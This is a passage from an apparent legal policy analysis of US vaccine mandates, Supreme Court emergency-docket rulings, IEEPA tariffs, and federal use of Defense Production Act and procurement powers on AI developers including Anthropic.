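| Employees of federal contractors | The Procurement Act of 1949 | A judge blocked it nationwide in December 2021, and Biden revoked it in May 2023 |
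| Civilian federal employees | The president's general authority over the federal workforce | A judge blocked it nationwide in January 2022, and Biden revoked it in May 2023 |
| Members of the armed forces | Military command authority | It stayed in force, with court protection for some religious objectors, until Congress ended it |

### The condition on Medicare and Medicaid money

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the health department agency that runs both programs, sets the conditions a facility must meet to receive payments. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Omnibus COVID-19 Health Care Staff Vaccination* (2021) added staff vaccination to those conditions on November 5, 2021, the day the OSHA rule came out. The CMS rule applied to 15 kinds of facility, including hospitals, nursing homes, hospices and dialysis centers, but not to ordinary doctors' offices, which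 CMS does not regulate directly.

Staff had to start vaccination by December 6 and finish by January 4, unless they had a medical or religious exemption or worked entirely from home. Nurses could not choose weekly tests instead, an option the OSHA rule gave workers such as supermarket cashiers.

The rule's economic analysis counted about 10.4 million staff and estimated that about 2.4 million people, including new hires, would need vaccination in the first year. Burr & Forman's *CMS Issues COVID-19 Health Care Staff Vaccination Interim Final Rule* (2021) gives a figure of over 17 million workers at about 76,000 providers, while the dissenting justices used 10 million.

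The case for the rule was strongest in nursing homes. Residents of long-term care facilities made up less than 1 percent of the population but more than 35 percent of COVID-19 deaths in the pandemic's first year. CMS also cited data showing that residents were infected at higher rates in homes where no more than 75 percent of staff were vaccinated. Those homes may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer staff or being in places with more infections. But in a study of frontline workers, vaccination had been 80 percent effective against infection, so it was reasonable to expect vaccinated staff to infect fewer residents. That protection was much weaker against Omicron, and CMS did not require boosters.

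Two groups of states sued. A federal judge in Missouri blocked the rule on November 29, and another in Louisiana did so the next day (Justia, *Biden v. Missouri*, 2022). After an appeals court narrowed the Louisiana order, the rule remained blocked in about half the states, and the government asked the Supreme Court to step in.

### Why five justices accepted it

The Medicare statute lets the health secretary set requirements for hospitals that he "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of their patients. According to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, the Supreme Court majority thought the vaccine rule "fits neatly" within that language. A nurse's vaccination directly affects her risk of infecting the patients Medicare pays her hospital to treat.

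The majority also relied on the department's past practice. Medicare's conditions already went beyond billing and accounting to cover the qualifications of health workers and how soon a hospital must examine a new patient, and many facilities had to run infection-control programs. Health workers were also used to vaccine requirements for diseases such as hepatitis B and measles, although those came mostly from states and employers, and CMS itself had never required staff to be vaccinated.

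The majority acknowledged that the new condition went further than earlier ones, but said the secretary had never faced an infection problem on this scale. In the OSHA case, the Court was much less willing to accept a new kind of rule. The difference is defensible, because an infection-control program in a hospital is a much closer precedent for a vaccine rule than a fire-exit standard in an office. But it shows that whether past practice supports a new rule depends a lot on how similar a judge requires the old measure to be.

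Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were the only members of the majority in both cases. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented in the Medicare case, joined by Justices Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett. He called the government's legal basis a "hodgepodge of provisions." The health and safety clause ends a list requiring a hospital to keep clinical records, have bylaws for its doctors and provide nursing around the clock, and Thomas read it as covering only administrative requirements of the same kind. The Court had read the CDC's statute this way in the eviction case, but the majority rejected that approach here because the secretary had long imposed conditions that went well beyond administration.

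Thomas also pointed out that the statutes for 5 of the 15 kinds of facility did not mention health and safety. The majority replied that those facilities employed less than 3 percent of the workers, and that their statutes could be read to include the same power. This reply is probably the weakest part of the majority's opinion, because a rule needs statutory authority even if it affects few workers.

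Alito wrote a second dissent, about procedure, for the same four justices. CMS had skipped advance public comment, which an agency may do only for "good cause." Alito objected that CMS had waited until ten months after vaccines became widely available and two months after Biden's announcement. He warned that agencies would now "regulate first and listen later." The majority accepted CMS's explanation that it needed the rule in place before winter. The OSHA rule came out on the same day, after the same two-month wait, so delay alone probably does not explain why the Court blocked it.

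Both rulings decided only whether the rules could operate while the lawsuits continued (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Court Watcher*, 2022). Ten states later asked the Supreme Court to review the health-worker rule more fully, but it declined in October 2022 (McKnight's Senior Living, *Supreme Court will not hear challenge to healthcare worker vaccine mandate*). CMS kept the rule until August 2023, about 21 months in total, including the weeks when it was blocked in some states.

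### Did health workers quit?

CMS acknowledged that "the most important inducement will be the fear of job loss." It expected some people to leave anyway, but thought facilities, which normally hired about 2.66 million people a year, could replace them. If 5 percent of the existing unvaccinated staff left, facilities would need to hire roughly 114,000 more people, about 4 percent above normal. CMS said it did not know whether refusals would be closer to 1 percent or 10 percent.

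Staff vaccination in nursing homes rose from 62 to 71 percent between the administration's first announcement and the rule's publication, according to CMS figures reported by the American Health Law Association (2021). By the spring of 2022 it was close to 90 percent. The rule does not account for all of that increase because, as with the OSHA rule, Delta and other mandates also contributed. A home's vaccination rate also rises when an unvaccinated worker leaves.

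State mandates offer a better comparison because some states adopted them in 2021 and others did not. In a study of nursing homes in *JAMA Health Forum*, McGarry and colleagues (2022) found that state mandates increased staff vaccination without worsening reported staff shortages. Three large health systems cited by CMS also reached staff vaccination rates of at least 97 percent after requiring vaccination. At one of them, Houston Methodist in Texas, about 150 of 26,000 employees resigned or lost their jobs.

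This evidence is less reassuring about small facilities. The ten states told the Supreme Court that the rule was especially disruptive for them. A nursing home with four night nurses has a serious problem if one quits, even if the national average barely changes. Mandates in a few states may also have been easier to absorb than a national one, because health workers could have moved elsewhere, although such moves would have made the early mandates look worse on staffing.

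Nursing homes had lost more than 200,000 jobs during the pandemic before the rule's deadlines, and employment began to recover slowly in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with predictions of a mass exodus. The rule probably raised vaccination with a modest loss of staff. Its effect on patients' deaths is harder to establish because the rule came fully into force as Omicron was infecting both vaccinated and unvaccinated staff.

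### A clause in every contract

Biden signed Executive Order 14042 on September 9, 2021. It required agencies to put a clause in most new and renewed contracts committing companies to follow guidance from a federal task force, and that guidance required vaccination. Companies with federal contracts employ roughly a fifth of American workers, so this contractor mandate potentially reached far more people than the health-worker rule.

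The order applied to subcontractors at every level but excluded grants, contracts worth $250,000 or less, and subcontracts that only supplied products. It covered people who worked on a federal contract and anyone who shared a workplace with them. If people on one floor of an office building worked on a federal contract, an employee on another floor who served only private customers might also need a vaccine.

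Biden relied entirely on the Procurement Act, which Congress passed in 1949 to organize federal purchasing. Its opening section says the purpose is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying things. Another section lets the president set policies he "considers necessary to carry out" the act. The government combined the two sections into an argument:

1. The president may set policies that make federal purchasing economical and efficient.
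2. Vaccinated employees miss fewer days of work.
3. Contractors with fewer absences finish their work more efficiently, which benefits the government.
4. The president may therefore require vaccination.

The D.C. Circuit had accepted a similar argument in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), when it upheld President Jimmy Carter's order requiring contractors to follow wage and price standards. The court asked whether the order had a "sufficiently close nexus," or connection, to economy and efficiency. In 2003 the same court said this test was so lenient that an order might pass even if it could raise the government's costs.

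Georgia and six other states sued, and a builders' association joined them. On December 7, 2021, a federal judge in Georgia issued a nationwide injunction against the mandate. Faegre Drinker (2022) counts five other district courts that blocked it, mostly within particular states.

### Four appeals courts

In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the first step of the government's argument. The judges conceded that vaccination might well reduce absences, but held that a law's statement of purpose does not authorize everything that serves that purpose. In their reading, the president can tell agencies how to use the purchasing powers Congress gave them, and those powers let an agency specify what it needs from a product or service. They found nothing in the act to suggest that every agency could set health standards for the employees of every supplier.

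The Eleventh Circuit also applied the major questions doctrine and pointed to laws in which Congress explicitly used contracts to pursue other goals. One requires service contractors to pay the minimum wage. Another, from 2018, lets agencies refuse to deal with companies that fail certain cybersecurity requirements. Congress would have had little reason to pass these laws if the president could already impose any condition with some link to efficiency.

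The Fifth Circuit upheld a separate injunction in *Louisiana v. Biden* that December. It reasoned that if preventing absences were enough to justify the mandate, the president could presumably also require contractors' employees to keep their body weight below some limit. In January 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled against the mandate in *Kentucky v. Biden*. It read the act as a way to make the government's purchasing system efficient, not the internal operations of its contractors.

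The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* in April 2023. It held that the major questions doctrine limits agencies, not the president, and that the mandate would be lawful even if the doctrine applied. In its view, Biden was acting like any large customer that sets terms for its suppliers. It also thought the link between vaccination and fewer contract disruptions was close enough to justify the mandate.

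The Ninth Circuit's strongest evidence was past practice. Presidents had used procurement orders for decades to ban discrimination by contractors, and later to require paid sick leave and checks on employees' right to work in the United States, while Congress left the key wording essentially unchanged. The Eleventh Circuit answered that the antidiscrimination orders rested on several laws together, and that past practice cannot expand what a statute's text allows. I find the objection to treating a statute's purpose as a grant of power more convincing, but the contractor mandate did have some history behind it, which the three courts that rejected the mandate did not think was close enough.

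The disagreement never reached the Supreme Court. Biden revoked the order on May 9, 2023, three weeks after the Ninth Circuit's decision. In June, the Eighth Circuit dismissed a pending appeal in *Missouri v. Biden* (2023) as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. In December the Ninth Circuit vacated its own decision for the same reason, so the government's one appellate victory no longer counts as precedent. Appeals courts have since split over whether the same act let Biden set a $15 minimum wage for contractors, with the Ninth Circuit this time ruling against the government and the Fifth Circuit ruling for it.

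Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate* explains that the August 2022 ruling limited the Georgia injunction to the parties in the case. The government could then have tried to enforce the mandate against many other companies but chose not to. The mandate therefore had legal effect for about three months and never reached a vaccination deadline.

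The order still changed some companies' behavior. Boeing required its American employees to get vaccinated because of the order, then dropped the requirement shortly after the nationwide injunction. By then, Boeing said, more than 92 percent of them had reported being vaccinated or received an exemption. That figure is an upper limit on the order's effect at Boeing, because it includes employees who were exempted and some who would have gotten vaccinated anyway.

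### Civilian employees and sailors

On the day he signed the contractor order, Biden also ordered the government's more than two million civilian employees to get vaccinated. The group Feds for Medical Freedom sued, and in January 2022 a federal judge in Texas blocked the requirement nationwide. The statutes Biden relied on let him regulate federal employees' "conduct." The judge doubted that getting vaccinated was workplace conduct, and quoted the OSHA decision from the week before.

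The appeal in *Feds for Medical Freedom v. Biden* was mostly about whether the employees could sue in district court. A 1978 law normally sends federal employees who face discipline to a special board, with court review afterward. A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit ruled for the government on that ground in April 2022. The full court disagreed in March 2023, reasoning that the employees were challenging a medical requirement before anyone had disciplined them, and it kept the injunction. Biden then revoked the order, and in December 2023 the Supreme Court vacated the lower-court rulings because the dispute was moot.

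The requirement for federal employees had largely achieved its aim before the judge blocked it. Employees had to be vaccinated by November 22, 2021, and by early December the White House reported that 92.5 percent of those covered had received at least one dose. For contractors, a court blocked the requirement before the deadline arrived.

The armed forces were different because few people disputed that a defense secretary could require vaccines, and service members already had to take several. Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered COVID-19 vaccination in August 2021. The main legal challenge came from religious objectors, including 35 members of Navy special warfare units, 26 of them SEALs. They relied on the First Amendment and on a 1993 law that requires the government to have a very strong reason to burden someone's religion. The Navy had a process for granting religious exemptions but had evidently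 granted almost none.

A judge barred the Navy from punishing the 35 or using their vaccination status in their assignments. The Supreme Court partly stayed his order in March 2022, in *Austin v. U.S. Navy SEALs 1-26*, which let the Navy consider vaccination again when deciding where to deploy them but left the protection against discharge in place. Kavanaugh wrote that judges should not interfere with the military chain of command in deployment decisions. Alito and Gorsuch dissented, arguing that the Court was giving the Navy too much deference on religious liberty. Later injunctions protected thousands of other sailors and air force members from discharge.

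Congress ended the military requirement through the defense authorization act of December 2022. By the time Austin rescinded it the next month, 96 percent of the force was fully vaccinated, and the services had discharged more than 8,000 people for refusing. That was a small share of the force but a substantial loss when recruiting was difficult.

### How close the purpose has to be

The health-worker rule had the closest link between the requirement and the program. Congress pays hospitals to treat patients and told the secretary to protect those patients, and an infected nurse can harm them directly. The link was less direct for the contractor mandate. Congress pays a company to repair a courthouse roof, and vaccinated roofers miss fewer days, which might save the government money. The same reasoning would support almost any rule that made roofers healthier, and the Fifth Circuit saw that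 as a reason to reject that reasoning.

A narrower contractor rule would have had a better chance in court. An agency could have required vaccination for contractors who entered nursing homes for veterans, or for crews who worked together in a submarine, where one infection could stop the project. The Eleventh Circuit noted that agencies may include restrictive terms "to the extent necessary" for their actual needs. Having each agency explain its need would have taken longer than issuing one presidential order, but the health-worker rule took two months to write and lasted much longer than the contractor mandate.

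The lesson is also an imperfect guide to future rulings. The health-worker rule survived by one vote, and the contractor mandate lost in three of the four appeals courts that ruled on its legality. A lawyer advising an agency could reasonably call the first kind of measure likely, but not certain, to survive in court.

### What the Constitution adds

*Biden v. Missouri* was about what Congress had authorized. Congress must also follow constitutional rules when it attaches conditions to money. The Supreme Court developed most of these rules in cases about grants to states, but they are useful for judging other funding conditions too.

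Congress must state the conditions of a federal grant to a state unambiguously. In *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), the Court compared such a grant to a contract, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms. Hospitals knew when they joined Medicare that the secretary could add health and safety conditions. It would be harder to say that they had also agreed to new rules on, for instance, how they invest their savings.

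**The condition must relate to the program.** *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court found the condition sufficiently related to the highway program because young people were driving across state lines to drink. This test is usually easy to pass.

**Federal funding conditions may not coerce states.** South Dakota could refuse the highway condition because the penalty was less than half a percent of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states that refused to expand Medicaid could lose all their existing Medicaid money, which was more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. Seven justices found this unconstitutional, and Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head." The rule protects states because the Constitution gives them a degree of independence from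 Congress. Courts have generally treated a private hospital's participation in Medicare as voluntary, even if the hospital gets half its income from the program and may feel just as trapped.

**Funding conditions cannot control speech outside the program.** Congress can decide which messages its money pays for. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, 6–2, a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court objected that the requirement dictated what the groups had to profess as their own belief, even in work they paid for themselves. Similarly, an agency generally cannot cancel a company's contract to punish it for speaking on a public issue.

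Suppose Congress offered AI developers free time on government computers and, in return, required them to report dangerous abilities in any model they trained there. The condition would be clear and closely related to the program, and a developer could refuse it by using its own computers. A further requirement that developers stop criticizing federal AI policy would very likely be unconstitutional. If Congress took highway money away from states that regulated AI, the states could argue that the condition had nothing to do with roads and, if the sum was large enough, that it was coercive.

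The condition is easier to defend in court because the developer can refuse it, but that freedom also makes it less effective. Few hospitals could give up Medicare, but a well-funded developer could do without free computing, just as Pfizer did without federal development money. AI developers can also refuse the contract terms the government has since sought from them, although a company that loses federal business can lose private customers as a result.

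## How quickly the courts ruled

The OSHA rule and the health-worker rule came out on the same day in November 2021, and the Supreme Court ruled on both 69 days later. The first CDC eviction ban lasted 330 days, although by the end five justices evidently thought it was illegal. In each case the Court was deciding an emergency application, not an ordinary appeal.

### Six days in August

A party that loses in a lower court can ask the Supreme Court for temporary relief, usually a stay of the lower court's ruling, while the appeal continues. The application goes to the justice responsible for that part of the country, who normally asks the other side to respond and refers anything important to all nine justices. Granting relief takes five votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026), the factual record in these cases may be thin,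 and the justices often give no reasons.

The Supreme Court decided the second eviction case in six days. On Friday, August 20, 2021, the D.C. Circuit refused to lift the stay that kept the ban in place, and the realtors applied to the Supreme Court the same day. The docket on SCOTUSblog shows that Chief Justice Roberts gave the government until noon on Monday to respond. The realtors replied on Tuesday, and the Court ended the ban on Thursday.

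Courts weigh four factors when they decide whether to grant a stay, as the Supreme Court set out in *Nken v. Holder* (2009):

1. whether the party asking for the stay has made a strong showing that it is likely to win the case
2. whether that party will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
3. whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties
4. where the public interest lies

The first factor usually matters most, but the others can keep an illegal measure in force for a while. In May 2021 the district judge ruled that the CDC had no power to ban evictions, then stayed the ruling because the government had at least raised a "serious legal question" and the other factors favored the government. That June, Justice Kavanaugh relied on similar balancing when he voted to leave the ban in place.

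By August the majority thought the balance had shifted toward the landlords, because they were losing rent they might never recover and the government had had three more months to distribute the aid. Breyer weighed the same factors but disagreed. The country had about 150,000 new infections a day, and he thought illness and death were harder to reverse than lost rent, which Congress had already provided money to cover.

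A stay is meant to be temporary, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it may be "the last meaningful ruling in the case." The August eviction ban was due to last 61 days, while even in a recent fast-tracked case on emergency tariffs, the Court took about five months to rule after agreeing to hear it.

### How long each measure lasted

| Measure | Issued | First broad court order against it | Supreme Court action | Time in force |
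|---|---|---|---|---|
| First eviction ban | September 4, 2020 | May 5, 2021, stayed nine days later | Left it in place on June 29, 2021 | 330 days, until it expired |
| August eviction ban | August 3, 2021 | None before the Supreme Court's | Ended it on August 26, 2021 | 23 days |
| OSHA rule | November 5, 2021 | November 6, 2021 | Blocked it on January 13, 2022 | About 28 days |
| Health-worker rule | November 5, 2021 | November 29, 2021, in some states | Allowed it on January 13, 2022 | About 21 months, with a break of about six weeks in many states |
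| Contractor mandate | September 9, 2021 | December 7, 2021 | None | 89 days before the nationwide injunction |

The table leaves out some rulings that covered only a few states or only the people who had sued. The period from the first eviction order to the end of the second lasted 356 days, including a three-day gap with no federal ban.

The time it took to get a first ruling explains much of the variation in speed. The realtors challenged the earlier eviction ban in a trial court, which did not rule until May 2021. The OSHA rule's challengers could go directly to an appeals court. The courts ended the August eviction ban quickly because judges had already spent months on an almost identical order.

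What a measure achieves in a given number of days also depends on how soon it starts to work. The eviction ban protected tenants from the first day. The OSHA rule was in force for 28 days but produced no penalties because it never reached its main deadline. An official who expects to lose in court might therefore prefer a measure that works immediately, although it is uncomfortable to recommend planning around a probable defeat.

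### From South Bay to Tandon

The Supreme Court's first pandemic rulings were about state limits on worship. In the spring of 2020, California capped attendance at religious services at 25 percent of a building's capacity, with a maximum of 100 people. The South Bay United Pentecostal Church asked the Court to block the cap, and on May 29 the Court refused, 5–4.

Roberts explained in a concurrence that concerts, lectures and sporting events faced similar or stricter limits. He also wrote that judges lack the "background, competence, and expertise to assess public health" and so should not second-guess elected officials. This deference was in line with *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), which upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination.

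Six months later, on November 25, the Court ruled the other way in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. It voted 5–4 to block New York's limits of 10 or 25 people at religious services in areas with serious outbreaks. It held that New York had treated worship worse than some secular businesses, so the limits had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive way of achieving it. The state had a compelling purpose but, in the Court's view, could have achieved it with less restrictive rules.

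*Tandon v. Newsom* went further in April 2021. California limited gatherings in private homes to three households, whether for Bible study or a birthday party. The Court blocked the limit for the worshippers who had sued, again 5–4, because hair salons, shops and restaurants could bring more households together. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (Adler, Parmet, Tvrdy and Bartel, 2024) argues that this effectively lets worshippers opt out of a general health rule whenever the state makes a comparable exception for even one secular activity.

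The outcome changed in the little over ten months between *South Bay* and *Tandon* because Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who died in September 2020. The eight justices who took part in both cases voted on the same side each time. Some of them did write as if they had lost patience as the emergency wore on. In the New York case, Gorsuch said that even if the Constitution had taken a holiday during the pandemic, it "cannot become a sabbatical." But he had already voted against California in May.

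### More than a thousand decisions

The Supreme Court cases are a misleading guide to how most lawsuits ended. *Judicial Review of Public Health Powers Since the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Parmet and Khalik, 2023) covers 887 federal and 182 state decisions about pandemic orders from March 2020 to July 2022, drawn from a legal database and a list at Yale. Judges refused the plaintiffs' request in more than three-quarters of these decisions.

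Plaintiffs' chances of winning depended heavily on what they argued. The percentages below are calculated from Parmet and Khalik's counts, and one decision can appear in more than one row.

| Claim | Decisions | Plaintiffs won at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due process | 430 | 61 | 14% |
| Equal protection | 329 | 45 | 14% |
| Damage to contracts or property | 149 | 16 | 11% |
| Religious liberty, against gathering limits | 143 | 37 | 26% |
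| Religious liberty, against vaccine mandates | 81 | 21 | 26% |
| Administrative procedure | 85 | 33 | 39% |

Many of the plaintiffs in the last row argued that officials had skipped the usual steps for making a rule, such as taking public comment. An agency writing emergency rules has more control over whether it follows those steps than over the wording of its statute, at least if it has time.

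Parmet and Khalik counted each decision separately, so a case with a trial ruling and an appeal counts twice. They included rulings that higher courts later overturned, and they gave a county judge's decision the same weight as one from the Supreme Court. Only 124 of the decisions concerned federal measures, so the overall rate mostly describes lawsuits against governors, mayors and school boards, who usually have much broader powers over public health than a federal agency does.

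Mello, Jiang and Parmet later studied only the cases that plaintiffs won. They found 112 wins by March 2023, out of more than 1,000 lawsuits, according to Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic*. Most of these plaintiffs relied on religious liberty or argued that officials had exceeded their statutory powers. The passage quoted in Health Law Blog's *New Study Confirms Public Health Policy and Tools Were Weakened* (2024) calls the rulings "surprising departures" from earlier case law but also faults officials for failing to explain their decisions. Mello thinks it is reasonable for courts to demand clearer evidence as an emergency continues and scientists learn more.

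A government can win the great majority of its cases and still lose the most important ones. The federal government's loss in the eviction case ended the ban across the country, while a state that won 50 lawsuits over its mask rule would keep the rule only in that state.

### Is a week long enough?

Critics of the emergency docket object that the justices decide important questions without enough information or explanation. In a 2024 dissent in an air pollution case, Barrett urged caution in cases with "voluminous, technical records," because the justices had to work without full briefing or reasoned opinions from lower courts. Thomas, who has often voted to grant emergency relief, said the same year that the Court does not handle these applications in "a thorough way."

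Unexplained orders are also hard to follow. Judges disagreed, for example, about the meaning of the June 2021 eviction order, which only Kavanaugh had explained. Breyer insisted that it had settled nothing, "whatever one Justice might have said in a concurrence." The district judge counted Kavanaugh with the four dissenters and concluded that the government would probably lose. McFadden (2021), in *The Precedential Effects of the Supreme Court's Emergency Stays*, argues that the signals these orders send to lower courts often matter more than their effect on the parties. The worship cases support this. After *Tandon*, parents used the ruling to challenge school vaccination laws, and in 2023 a federal court ordered Mississippi to allow religious exemptions.

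Alito called the criticism of the Court "silly" in a 2021 speech. A better defense, which Kavanaugh made in 2025, is that someone has to decide what happens while a case continues. If the Supreme Court declines to step in, a lower court's temporary ruling governs, and that court may have had even less time. Kavanaugh thought a major federal policy should have one interim answer for the whole country, usually from the Supreme Court. Barrett's reason for keeping the explanations short is that a full opinion at an early stage could lock the justices into a view before they have heard the whole case.

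As a middle course, the Court can hear oral argument before deciding an emergency application. It did this for the OSHA and health-worker rules, and ruled on whether to block them six days after the argument. Such arguments are rare. The Congressional Research Service cites a commentator who counted only four occasions between 1971 and mid-2025.

The thin record probably did little harm in the eviction case, because the main dispute was over statutory wording that several courts had already analyzed. An AI case could be much harder. If the government ordered a frontier AI developer to shut down a model and the developer denied that the model was dangerous, the justices might have to assess disputed technical evidence in a few days. They would probably rely heavily on the statute's wording or on the government's account of the danger.

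### Changes since 2022

The Supreme Court has made several changes that would affect a new emergency order. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it used the major questions doctrine to reject a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, confirming that the doctrine applies beyond pandemics. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. This would have made little difference to the eviction and OSHA cases, where the Court had not deferred to the agencies, but it matters more in the lower courts. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but must do so in the statute.

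*Trump v. CASA* (2025) helps the government by limiting universal injunctions, which stop officials from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who never sued. Under *CASA*, an injunction generally may not go further than necessary to protect the plaintiffs.

The injunction against the contractor mandate applied nationwide for more than eight months before an appeals court narrowed it to the plaintiffs. Under *CASA*, the trial judge would probably have had to limit it that way from the start. Even the narrower injunction would have covered many contractors, since one plaintiff was a builders' association with members all over the country. Plaintiffs can also try to sue on behalf of a nationwide class.

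*CASA* would have given less protection to the eviction ban or the OSHA rule. The judge in the eviction case vacated an agency's order and the Fifth Circuit stayed an agency's rule, and neither remedy is an injunction. The Court expressly left open whether judges may still vacate agency rules for everyone. For now, a president who acts by executive order may be somewhat better protected than an agency that issues the same policy as a rule.

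The government also uses the emergency docket far more often than it did. By one count that the Congressional Research Service cites, the second Trump administration filed 30 applications between January 20 and November 6, 2025, and the Court had granted 24 of them. The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in sixteen years. The success rate may be high partly because the government can choose which defeats to appeal. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of these rulings, argues that the Court has also quietly changed how it applies the test for a stay. Either way, a lower court's order against an emergency measure is now less likely to be final than it was in 2021.

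### A year of emergency tariffs

In early 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared national emergency. He cited drug trafficking and trade deficits as emergencies. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) says that in practice he used the tariffs to pressure other countries. Small businesses and several states sued.

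The first of these tariffs, on Chinese goods, took effect on February 4, 2025. The Court of International Trade ruled against the program on May 28, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day, so importers kept paying. The Supreme Court heard argument in November and decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) on February 20, 2026. It held, 6–3, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. By then the government had been collecting them for 381 days, longer than the first eviction ban lasted.

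This case got the full briefing and argument that critics of the emergency docket ask for, but that process left an illegal measure in force for almost nine months after the first court ruled against it. By contrast, the August eviction ban, which the Court ended after a week of briefing, lasted 23 days.

The six justices in the majority agreed on the result but not on the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it. According to the law firm Venable (2026), they reasoned that tariffs involve Congress's power over taxes and spending, so a reasonable reader would expect Congress to hand over that power clearly and not through a general word such as "regulate." Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

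The government had argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency powers or foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both points, and wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes," as Reason (2026) reported. He noted that the Court had already rejected a similar argument in the student loan case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). Only three justices signed this part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts as a majority opinion would. But majorities had already applied the doctrine to emergency powers in the eviction, OSHA and student loan cases, and those decisions still stand.

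Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against the government in all four of those cases. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh rejected the eviction ban, the OSHA rule and debt cancellation but would have allowed the tariffs. Kagan and Sotomayor voted to reject only the tariffs. A government lawyer defending an AI emergency order would therefore need different arguments for different justices. If the order restricted foreign trade, such as exports of AI chips, the three tariff dissenters might be receptive. If it stopped companies from training models inside the United States, the lawyer would probably need statutory text clear enough to persuade Kagan and at least two of the justices who have asked Congress to speak clearly.

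## Emergency and procurement powers used on AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The federal government first used one of these older statutes on frontier AI developers on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act only to require companies to report on their largest AI models. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a stronger part of the Act against one developer, Anthropic, then excluded it from defense work under a procurement law.

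None of these actions followed an emergency declaration about an AI incident, and no president appears to have made one as of early December 2026. Two existing declarations concern AI indirectly. Biden declared an emergency in August 2023 over American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, partly because of the electricity that "the next generation of technology" would need.

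### Reports on the largest models

Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department had used the section for decades to survey industries that supply the military. Willfully refusing to answer carries the same criminal penalties as refusing a rated order.

The order covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip of the time. At full speed, it would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days, but real training runs use well under full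 capacity, so a month is more realistic. Apparently no existing model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order.

Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and how they protected the work from hackers and spies. They also had to report the results of safety tests and who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model. But they did not need permission to train or release a model, even if they reported that it could help design a biological weapon.

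The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel AI developers to report to the Commerce Department. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, but never finished it. The reports submitted under the Act were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

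The order also used an actual emergency power. It directed the department to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law Trump used to impose tariffs, to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The department proposed that rule in January 2024 and apparently never completed it either.

Critics, including trade groups and Republican officials, objected that Biden was regulating AI under a law about military supplies. The government was not trying to buy these models and had no shortage of them. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, and the critics thought a continuing duty to report safety tests looked more like the start of a licensing system than a survey of suppliers.

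The administration could reply that section 705 also authorizes studies of the industries that national defense depends on, and that the Act's definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure. The military also expected to use these models, so it had reason to ask whether they were reliable and secure. This defense is fairly strong for questions about computing clusters and stolen weights, but weaker for tests of what a model might help a civilian criminal do. Even so, the major questions doctrine would have been hard to invoke against a reporting duty that covered perhaps 15 companies and cost them far less than the eviction ban cost landlords.

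No court reviewed the order, because no company appears to have sued. Several of the largest developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share safety information, so the order added little to what they had publicly accepted. It lasted 448 days, longer than the first eviction ban. It ended because the presidency changed hands, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

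### Two restrictions on Claude

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. At least OpenAI's was an "other transaction" agreement, like the Army's vaccine deal with Pfizer. The department initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI.

The military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the company as the first frontier AI developer to put models on classified government networks. In September 2025 the Defense Department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses," according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on Anthropic's court filing. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on using Claude for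 mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose title the administration has changed from Secretary of Defense to Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days.

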